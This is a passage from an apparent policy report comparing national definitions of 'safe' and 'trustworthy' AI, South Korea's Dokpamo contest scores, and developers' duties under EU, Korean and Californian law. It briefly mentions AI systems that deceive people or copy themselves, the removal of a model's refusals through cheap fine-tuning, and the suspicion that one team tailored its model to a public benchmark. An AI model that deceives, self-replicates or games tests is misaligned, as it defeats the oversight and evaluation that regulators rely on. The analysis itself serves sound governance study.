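The Japanese government supports model development separately, for example through GENIAC. This economy ministry programme began in 2024 and mainly helps developers pay for computing. The definition and tools are guidance for companies, so they do not by themselves bind a developer that takes this money. Publicly supported developers have often been more concerned about supply. Chavez reports that the developers of Fugaku-LLM, a model trained on a public supercomputer, wanted language models that did not rely on foreign technology.

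### Political content in American and Chinese rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy and does not fund model development. Trump justified it partly by the need for "reliable outputs", arguing that ideological bias distorts their quality and accuracy.

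The order sets two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore meet part of the second principle through disclosure, such as publishing the standing instructions it gives the model.

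Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and collect documents from vendors, including acceptable use rules and a description of the model and its limits. They also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't include a standard set of questions or a maximum error rate, so two agencies could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

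China's rules are far more precise. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political stability. In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The committee listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes terrorism and violence alongside subverting state power and damaging the country's image. The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of individual rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information. In the last group, the committee defines unreliable content as content that contains no serious error but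 does not help the user. This is a lower standard than the engineering one.

The 2024 document also attaches numbers to many of its requirements:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample or question bank | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
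| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank | At most 5% refused |

The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture. A developer therefore cannot pass the test by having the model refuse every sensitive question, and has to train it to give acceptable answers. The pass thresholds are stricter for political content than for dangerous content. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass that part of the test.

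The committee also told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including systems that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

### Seven meanings

These documents use "safe", "reliable" and "trustworthy" in at least seven ways. A model may count as safe or trustworthy because its developers obtained the training data lawfully, or because its answers are harmless, factually accurate, or consistent with national values or political neutrality. Officials may also mean that the model resists cyberattacks, that it cannot contribute to a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control, or that foreigners cannot cut off access to it.

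In the table, "stated" means an official or project text gives the meaning as an aim or requirement, and "tested" means a public body has also described or run a test for it. A dash means the documents discussed here give no clear support.

| Programme or rules | Lawful data | Harmless answers | Factual accuracy | National values or neutrality | Cyber-security | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Continued access |
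|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: TAIDE and evaluation centre | Stated | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | – |
| Netherlands: GPT-NL | Stated | – | – | Stated | – | – | Stated |
| EU: OpenEuroLLM | Stated | – | – | Stated | – | – | Stated |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | – | Stated | – | – | Stated | – | Stated |
| Japan: AISI and Fugaku-LLM | – | Tested | – | – | Tested | – | Stated |
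| US purchasing rules | – | – | Stated | Stated | – | – | – |
| China's 2024 requirements | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Stated | Stated | – |

National values or neutrality is the most common meaning and appears in five of the seven rows, although an engineer would not normally count it as safety or reliability. Harmless answers, in four rows, and factual accuracy, in only three, fit the engineering definitions best. "Tested" covers tests of very different quality, including Taiwan's check of vocabulary. China's accuracy requirement applies only to sensitive services.

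Catastrophic risk is almost absent from these documents, though it is a main concern of Britain's AI Security Institute. The omission is reasonable for small models such as Prelude 9B, which add little dangerous ability to what better open models already offer, but it would be a serious gap in a programme that aimed to build frontier models.

### Where the meanings conflict

A government can't always have all of these qualities at once. The clearest conflict is between required political answers and accuracy. Suppose a Chinese model refuses 95 percent of the questions on the forbidden list, as the 2024 document requires, and some of those questions have well-documented factual answers. The model can score at most 5 percent for accuracy on those questions. An overall score would barely reveal this, so testers have to report the sensitive questions separately. If politically sensitive questions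 made up 2 percent of a general knowledge test, and the model answered everything else perfectly, it could still score 98.1 percent.

The American principles mostly agree in the cases that prompted them, such as an image generator changing the race of historical figures, which was both inaccurate and ideological. They can conflict when the evidence favours one party's position, because a developer anxious to look neutral may train a model to present both sides as equally well supported. The order ranks neither principle above the other. It also lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it objects to, although psychologists study it empirically and disagree about how well tests of it predict behaviour. A truthful model should describe that research, including the doubts, but a cautious vendor might prefer it to avoid the subject.

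Taiwan's two aims usually reinforce each other. A model that gives the correct date for National Day, for example, is more accurate and also better reflects Taiwan. The aims can conflict on contested questions. Asked about Taiwan's legal status, one model might give the government's position and another might describe the international dispute. The second answer could be more informative but score lower on values.

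Using only lawful data can also reduce accuracy, because a developer who needs permission for everything has less text for training. A detailed Control Yuan investigation found that TAIDE's team negotiated licences one owner at a time and obtained only 58 datasets from public bodies. The digital ministry supplied about 1,692 more, but the team used none of them. Much of the government's open data consists of statistics and lists, which are of little use for teaching a model to write. Of 186 government websites, only 4 had waived copyright in a way that let developers copy their text freely. The state's Central News Agency asked the team to pay, while a private news site offered its articles for free.

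Even these licences covered only the text that TAIDE's developers added to Llama, not the data Meta had used. GPT-NL's developers trained their model from scratch, so they can make a claim about the whole model, but they had much less text to use.

Open release creates a different conflict, because it helps outside auditors but, as Lu and colleagues note, also helps people who want to fine-tune the model for malicious purposes. It also makes the Dutch promise to publishers harder to keep. The developers cannot filter the answers of copies that other people run, so they have to stop the model from memorising the articles.

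Governments also have to choose between security and access. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs bans models from China on a platform that Taiwanese agencies share, and requires every other model to go through the evaluation centre. The ban is understandable given the military threat from China, but it rules out several of the best open-weight models, which would otherwise be the obvious fallback if American companies cut off access. The ministry could decide that hidden behaviour is a worse risk than a weaker fallback, but a single promise of "safe and reliable" AI hides that choice.

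### Whether vague wording is defensible

Officials have a good argument for leaving some of this open. AISI notes that companies replace products within months. A ministry that had written a detailed chatbot test into a five-year grant in 2023 would have left out agents that browse the web and run code. AISI also notes that countries include different things in AI safety, from the security of the system itself to intellectual property, and that the definition of "AI security" has not yet settled. The international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now refers to measurement and evaluation.

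Precise rules can also test for the wrong things. Taiwan's keyword tests are easy to repeat and score, but they measure only a small part of what a user would call reliability. China's numerical requirements are even easier to audit, but they make political obedience a condition of passing. Developers also have a reason to train for a score once it is public. The American order directs the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive, partly so that vendors can find their own ways to comply.

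A promise of "trustworthy" AI is hard to audit. The Control Yuan could firmly criticize TAIDE's data and staffing because it could count them. It found that the number of full-time engineers had fallen from six to two and part-time staff from 32 to 22, and it questioned whether the project could keep up. To judge the model's quality, the investigators had the science council's comparison on five tasks, where a TAIDE model with 8 billion parameters came close to a Llama model with 70 billion. The comparison is useful evidence that the model could write and translate, but none of the tasks measured whether it was trustworthy.

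Rapid changes in technology are a better reason to update the tests than to leave the harms undefined. Ways of attacking a chatbot change every few months, but a government could have decided in 2023 that a chatbot advising on benefits must not cost people money they are owed, and that aim would still make sense. The government could write the harm and the acceptable error rate into the grant agreement and let an independent tester update the questions, keeping them secret to make it harder for the developer to train for them.

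The cost of such a test depends on how low an error rate the government wants to demonstrate. If a model answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a harmful error, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than 1 answer in 200 is harmful therefore takes about 600 questions with no harmful errors, and showing fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even a project of TAIDE's size can afford the 600-question test, but it may not be able to afford the larger one. A ministry that cannot pay for the larger test should promise a less strict limit on harmful errors.

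## How funders score and select the models they pay for

A government can announce funding for "safe and reliable" models without defining the terms, but it has to rank developers when several compete for the same money. South Korea's science ministry published every team's scores for the latest round of its national contest, so outsiders can estimate how much safety counted.

The contest is the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans shorten to Dokpamo. It began with five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage. The ministry supplies chips and data, revises the goals every six months and eliminates teams after each round. The project originally aimed for a model with 95 percent of the performance of the world's best.

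### How Naver Cloud lost its place

The ministry announced the first-round results in January 2026. Of the 100 points available, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) counted for 40, scores from ten outside experts for 35, and scores from 49 experienced AI users for 25. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry eliminated NC AI, which came last. Naver Cloud finished in the top four, which would normally have been enough to advance, but the ministry removed it for failing a separate test of independence.

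According to DigitalToday, that test allowed a team to use open-source software, but the team had to start from newly initialised weights and do all the training itself. It also had to be able to improve and control its model in any situation, disclose what it had borrowed and obey the licences. Naver Cloud's problem was training rather than licensing, because it had used open-source encoders, the components that turn video and audio into numbers a model can process, without retraining them from scratch.

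The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project did not require everything to be made in-house, but he wanted core capabilities that Korea could control and improve "even in a crisis", DigitalToday reports. Nobody can take back an openly licensed encoder that a team has already downloaded, so the rule tests a team's skill more than its security of supply. A team that has trained its own encoder can build a better one later, whatever foreign developers publish. The rule is also stricter than many governments could accept, because it would exclude every model adapted from an existing base.

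Naver Cloud declined to reapply, and in February the ministry gave the open place to Motif Technologies, a small start-up. Motif received 768 Nvidia B200 chips and up to 11.75 billion won in data support, according to DigitalToday.

### The scores of August 2026

The second round kept the same division between benchmarks, experts and users. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results:

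| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

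Artificial Analysis, a private company in San Francisco, runs the same nine tests on models from around the world. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body, provides the national benchmark. Ten experts read the teams' documents and questioned the teams over about five days, and the ministry dropped the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. The 49 start-up heads and 185 members of the public tried the models and rated each from 1 to 5. The ministry chose the public panel at random from volunteers, with quotas for age and sex.

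### What safety and reliability were worth

Only the national benchmark had named safety tests. On 20 August the ministry said the benchmark covered seven areas. Seo (서, 2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, lists them as mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the seven counted equally, safety and reliability together were worth 2/7 of the benchmark's 15 points, or about 4.3 points in 100. The fuller results a week later listed an eighth area, "social safety". If all eight counted equally, the three safety and reliability areas were worth about 5.6 points.

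The areas cannot have counted equally, because Upstage had the highest raw total, 732.4 against SK Telecom's 728.7, yet SK Telecom received more of the 15 points. The ministry must have weighted some areas more heavily, but it did not publish the weights. The weighting probably makes little difference to how much safety and reliability count overall. Even if each of the three safety and reliability areas counted twice as much as each of the other five, together they would carry only 8.2 points.

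The first round was similar. The national benchmark was worth 10 points and covered five areas, so safety and reliability would have carried 4 points if the areas counted equally. The AI Safety Institute helped with those tests. After the round, people asked the ministry for stronger checks on independence and practical usefulness, and it raised the points for these from 10 to 15.

The national benchmark had little influence on the result because the teams' scores on it hardly differed. The average was 13.05 out of 15, and only 0.7 points separated first from last, compared with 4.1 points on the Artificial Analysis index and 5.0 across the two user panels. The four teams would have finished in the same order if the ministry had left the national benchmark out. Even a perfect 15 on it would not have saved Motif, because its total would have been 68.1, still below LG's 69.0.

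Perhaps all four models really were about equally safe. But an average of 87 percent also suggests that many of the questions were easy for models of this size. LG was relatively good on safety and Upstage on reliability, but adding all the areas together largely hid these differences.

Safety and reliability also entered the contest less directly. Seo's article on the index results lists the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. None of them tests safety, though one measures how often a model gets facts right or invents them. The experts marked development strategy and technology (10 points), results and plans (10 points), and wider impact (15 points). None of these headings mentions safety, but the experts could still reward it. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG earned credit for its attention to developing "safe and trustworthy AI".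 LG also came first with the experts, but by only 0.2 points.

### No pass mark for safety

In the second round, the ministry again checked that every team met a minimum standard of independence. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* says the standard has technical, policy and ethical parts, but in the first round the ethical part covered licences and openness about borrowed work. The ministry's published explanations don't mention a minimum score for safety.

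Without a minimum score, a team can make up for a dangerous model with good marks elsewhere. If the seven areas counted equally, SK Telecom could have scored zero for both safety and reliability and still advanced, with at least 66.3 points to Motif's 65.8. If there were eight equally weighted areas and it scored zero in three, it would probably have come last by a fraction of a point.

Funders can arguably treat independence more strictly than safety at this stage, because a developer can often fix unsafe answers in a few weeks of post-training, while a team that has built on someone else's weights has to start again. Eliminating a promising developer halfway through because an early version answered some questions badly would make little sense. A safety pass mark makes more sense before a team publishes its weights or a ministry uses the model, and the ministry could have told the teams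 at the start what that mark would be.

### Why the leader on the global index went out

Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the international measure of capability, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The ministry called it the best model from any country other than the United States and China. Motif trained it from scratch in about six months. It has 314 billion parameters but uses only 13.2 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026).

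Much of the argument that followed was about how Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a 4-point lead in the contest. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that the ministry simply multiplied each index score by 25/100. The larger problem for Motif was that the index is hard and the other parts of the contest were marked generously. Claude Opus, then at 63 on the index, would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points, while the experts gave every Korean team at least 27 of the 35 points they could award.

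The choice of scale mattered because the contest was close. If the ministry had given the best Korean model on the index the full 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points and LG with 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated. If the ministry had rescaled all five parts this way, LG would have stayed ahead by about 0.6 points. Neither method is obviously wrong, and a funder has to choose one before it sees the results.

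The user panels decided who was eliminated. Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports that the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told the briefing it was hard to call any one part of the evaluation decisive and that the public panel had not changed the outcome. He was right about the public panel, since LG would still have led Motif by 1.3 points without it. But if neither user panel had counted, Motif would have led LG by 51.7 points to 50.1.

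Motif complained that ordinary users may prefer a famous company's model if they know who made it. That is possible, but the start-up heads, who presumably had less reason to be impressed by a large company, gave Motif an average of 2.8 out of 5 and SK Telecom 3.9. They gave Upstage, a start-up like Motif, 3.6. A blind test would show whether knowing the maker affects the scores. Testing every model through the same website would also help, because the panels may have been judging the teams' web design as well as their models. Park Seung-hee, an executive at the Korean company Nara Knowledge Information, wants evaluators to record which version of the model and which surrounding system they tested, so that others can repeat the test. Seo (서, 2026) collected this and other proposals for the third round in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*.

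### What the critics wanted changed

Lee Seung-hyun (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the ministry's decision to limit the index to 25 points. The index tests models only in English, and Motif came narrowly last on the Korean national benchmark. Lee also warned that if one foreign ranking decided the contest, every team would train for it, and the government would be paying to improve companies' positions in a private firm's ranking.

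Some people suspected Motif of tailoring its model to the index's tests. Lee notes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index, although the company said it had done no special training to raise its score. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and it found no evidence of systematic memorising or of tailoring the model to the tests. The same concern applies equally to safety tests.

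Lee was less satisfied with the expert scoring, in which ten people controlled 35 points and made judgments that outsiders cannot reproduce. He proposed measuring usefulness by how often a model completes set tasks, which would bring the contest closer to what engineers mean by reliability. He also suggested measuring response times and running costs, and using the results of trials in public services and industry.

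In *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, Ahn Kwang-seop (안, 2026) argued that eliminating any of the four teams would have caused a row, because the government had never settled what the project was for. That seems right. If the aim was to reach the frontier, eliminating Motif was odd, but if it was to supply Korean offices and factories with a useful assistant, the users' ratings deserved a lot of weight. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University wanted models that suit Korean manufacturing, language, culture and security needs. None of the critics in Seo's article asked for a minimum safety score.

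The ministry made the dispute worse by withholding the scores at first. It feared that publishing them would stigmatise the weaker teams, as it thought had happened after the first round. It named the leader in each category on 20 August and released everything a week later, after Motif asked for the details and the other teams agreed. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports the ministry's defence that all four teams had helped set the criteria and had not objected to the final version. Motif filed a six-page appeal anyway. According to *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement* (Kim, 2026), the government had rejected the appeal by 10 September in a single line, without giving reasons, though officials planned to meet the company to explain.

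### The third round and a possible frontier project

The three surviving teams are competing for two places. The ministry planned to give each team about 1,000 B200 chips in the second half of 2026, which would cost about 40 billion won per team to rent. It also planned to settle the new scoring with the companies. In *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, Park (박, 2026) expected the ministry to name the two winners early in 2027.

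The contest may change before then. Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026) raised the prospect of a new system in 2027. To reach 95 percent of the leading models' performance, a team would have needed more than 57 on the index, and even Motif was 10 points short. Ryu said there was growing agreement on concentrating support on one model close to the frontier. A ministry official said several companies might form a joint company to do this, or one might lead.

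Such a project would need different safety criteria. An average score over questions about safety, Korean and mathematics is a poor measure of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The ministry would need to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which results would stop a release.

The ministry is already paying for a model with dangerous skills. After Anthropic's Mythos showed how well an AI system could find software flaws, the ministry announced a separate contest for a Korean cybersecurity model. SK Telecom entered with Upstage, and LG entered with Naver Cloud, which the ministry had removed from the main contest in January. Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* lists the criteria as technical capability and experience (30 points), development goals (30 points),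 and marketability and impact (40 points). The winner was due to be chosen in early September and to receive 256 B200 chips in stages until July 2027.

That list includes no separate points for preventing misuse, though experts might consider it under the development goals. A model that finds flaws for a hospital's defenders can find the same flaws for an attacker, so who may use the model and whether the developer publishes its weights matter more here than in the main contest. Those two issues should have had their own heading.

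### Buying for a particular use in Britain and Japan

Britain's Sovereign AI fund starts instead from problems in public services. On 31 August 2026 it opened the first four competitions of a £100 million procurement scheme, for tools to improve productivity in the National Health Service, make AI computing more efficient, connect AI to defence systems, and test the security of AI agents. These tools need not be foundation models. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* says that the fund, the departments involved and independent technical experts will judge applications against published criteria, but the announcement itself gives no weights for safety or anything else.

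The winners of the agent competition will help organisations understand and manage the risks of AI agents, so the government is paying partly for safety. The health competition covers systems that coordinate care and support decisions, where an error could hurt a patient. The fund is seeking prototypes ready for testing in real conditions, and counting their errors in those tests would give stronger evidence than the Korean user ratings.

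Japan also pays for models with narrow uses. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) runs the programme behind GENIAC, the economy ministry's support for AI developers. NEDO outlines one project, a security-camera model by the company Asilla, in *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*. Asilla is adapting Qwen3.5, an open model from China's Alibaba, using 8 million recordings of unusual events. The project could not have entered the Korean contest, which requires training from newly initialised weights. NEDO evidently cared less about that than about what the finished model could do in shops and offices.

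The outline describes the funded work but not how NEDO chose it. It does commit Asilla to comparing its model with existing ones on identifying unusual events, understanding what is happening and accuracy at real sites. Reliability is much easier to test here than it was in Korea because the task is so specific, but the choice of measure still matters. Suppose a camera system checks 100,000 clips a day and only 10 show an incident. A system that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 percent accurate but would miss all 10. The funder would need separate figures for missed incidents, which could leave an injured person without help, and false alarms, which could send a guard after an innocent customer.

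## The legal duties of publicly funded and private developers

Public funding alone changes a developer's duties under AI law very little. The European Union, South Korea and California regulate developers according to how large their models are, how they release them and what people use them for. None of the three has separate safety rules for models that a government paid for. Public bodies do have extra duties, such as answering freedom of information requests, but these come from older laws about government and don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. A funder that wants stricter safety requirements than the law sets has to write them into the funding contract.

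### Who answers for a model in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. Under Article 3(3), the provider can be a company or a "public authority, agency or other body", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Contributing €13.5 million to GPT-NL therefore does not by itself make the Dutch economic affairs ministry its provider. A ministry would be a provider if it hired a contractor to train a model and published the model under the ministry's own name.

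Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts (summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). OpenEuroLLM's 20 institutions have good reason to agree in writing who the provider is, because the Commission can fine the provider.

The Act's exclusion for science may not cover a university's model. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads this narrowly, because "sole" rules out any model with a second purpose. The commentary cites three legal scholars who argue that the exclusion probably ends once a developer releases a model to the public. An introductory recital refers more broadly to people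 who "develop or use" models for research, but Pistillo notes that a recital cannot override an article. A consortium that publishes weights for businesses and town councils to use clearly has purposes besides research.

Article 2(8) also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. In practice, developers still have to keep records of their training data during this stage so that they can summarise it later.

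The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies equally to public and private bodies, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows. A system that both an army and a hospital use therefore stays within the Act. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, such as ordinary policing. Article 2(3) mentions only systems, while the research exclusion mentions both systems and models, so a defence ministry that funds a general-purpose model for wide release should not rely on the national security exclusion.

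A university could also argue that the Act's duties do not apply to it because posting free weights is not commercial. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The argument is weak, because the definition expressly includes free supply and the Commission treats downloads as a way of placing a model on the market, but only the EU's Court of Justice could settle it.

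### What the AI Act requires of each kind of model

The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Providers of these models have had the following duties since 2 August 2025:

| Duty | Article | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
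|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
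| Evaluation, including red teaming | 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

The developer of an open-source model without systemic risk therefore has two main duties, both concerning the model's training data. Of the seven meanings of "safe" and "trustworthy" in government programmes, lawful data is the only one that EU law enforces for such a model at release.

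According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a licence does not qualify for the open-source relief if it bans commercial use, limits the number of users or charges some customers. A qualifying licence may require credit to the developer and include proportionate safeguards against dangerous uses. Eleven of the government-backed language models in CNAS's January count have restrictive licences, and any of them that reached the EU market would probably need the full documentation. A developer would also lose the relief if it charged companies for a licence in order to pay the newspapers that supplied its data.

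Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers under Article 101 up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 makes no exception for public providers, although Article 99 lets each country decide to what extent to fine its own public authorities for breaking other parts of the Act. The maximum fine would exceed GPT-NL's whole grant, but the law requires fines to be proportionate. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

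The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets welfare benefits, but did not delay anything described above, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A public role matters most in this part of the Act. A high-risk system already in use normally has to comply only after a significant change to its design, but if its intended users are public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

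### How much computing brings the safety duties

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Article 51(2)). The standard estimate is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Switzerland's Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, therefore took

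6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 63 percent of the threshold. The chips give a similar answer. Six million GPU hours is 2.16 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly 30 percent of its theoretical maximum, which is normal for a large training run.

Apertus is fairly comfortably below the threshold. Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent, and a figure 30 percent higher would still be only 8.2 × 10²⁴. The guidelines count the computing a developer uses to generate its own artificial training data, even data it later discards, but they exclude failed experiments. If failed experiments counted, Epoch AI's range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run would give a total between 7.6 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵, and Apertus might exceed the threshold.

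With the same 15 trillion tokens, a model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. With 70 billion parameters, it would need about 24 trillion tokens. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token can be much larger without reaching the threshold. South Korea's Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters but uses 13.2 billion for each token, so it would reach the threshold only after about 126 trillion tokens.

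About two-thirds of the government-backed models in CNAS's index have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Most publicly funded developers therefore have no duty under the AI Act to red-team their models or report accidents involving them, and neither does a private company with a model of the same size. That is reasonable for weak models, but the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures the computing used in training, and developers need less computing every year to reach the same ability. A model below the threshold today may be as capable as one that was well above it in 2024. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or by designating a model as a systemic risk (Articles 51 and 52). A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

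### Developers who adapt someone else's model

Many publicly funded developers start from a base model, and most of them have none of a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines count a developer who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. Even then, the developer has to document only the changes and the new data.

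Singapore's team, for example, trained Llama on another 200 billion tokens to make its 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model, which took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Meta had trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so the team added a little over 1 percent. It would have had to add 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original training.

If a developer cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², unless the original is a systemic-risk model. SEA-LION's extra training would exceed that threshold. Whether the same work makes a developer a provider could therefore depend on what the base model's maker had disclosed.

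The rule spares small teams a lot of paperwork, but it handles safety poorly because a developer can remove a model's refusals with far less than a third of the compute used to train it. A ministry that funds an adaptation should not assume that the base model's developer is legally responsible for what the adaptation does.

### South Korea, California, Britain and Washington

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for "high-performance" AI start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold and about 16 times the amount used to train Apertus. Developers of models above that level may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report what they have done, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Baker Botts reports that the draft safety rules combined the computing threshold with other, risk-based criteria.

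The models in Korea's national contest are almost certainly too small to fall under the law's safety duties. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters. Even on the extreme assumption that it used all of them for every token, training on 30 trillion tokens would take only 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The contest rules were therefore the science ministry's main way to require safety work from the teams it funded, and they set no minimum safety score.

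The Act also covers "high-impact" uses, whatever the size of the model. Operators must arrange human oversight, document their safety measures and have a plan to protect users. The penalties are mild. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) will not begin until 22 January 2027, though the ministry can already order corrections or suspend a dangerous service. Some companies have done more than the law requires. The telecoms company KT analysed the Act before listing 11 risks of its own, from self-harm to weapons. Its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) describes tests for harmful answers and needless refusals.

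California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and applies to anyone who trains a model above it. The heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. A state-backed institute with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and avoid the strictest rules, even though its model would be as dangerous as a rich company's. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators removed compulsory independent audits from the bill and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million before passing it. The law also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing.

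Britain has no comparable statute. Developers there must obey general laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, but no law requires them to test a frontier model before release, whether its funding is public or private.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government the blocking power but set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. All three proposals concern frontier AI, so they would probably have little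 effect on the small models that most governments fund.

### Duties that come with public status or public money

Freedom of information laws create the clearest difference between public and private developers. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers ministries and universities but not ordinary companies. A journalist could ask a university for its red-teaming results and would normally get a reply within 20 working days, although the university could refuse on grounds such as commercial harm or national security. If a company had trained the model with a grant, the journalist could ask the ministry for the grant agreement and any test results the ministry held, but could not make the company search its own files. Parliament can also exempt a public body from the Act, as it did when it set up ARIA, the agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. In California, *SB 53* similarly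 exempts certain safety reports that companies submit to the state from the state's public records law.

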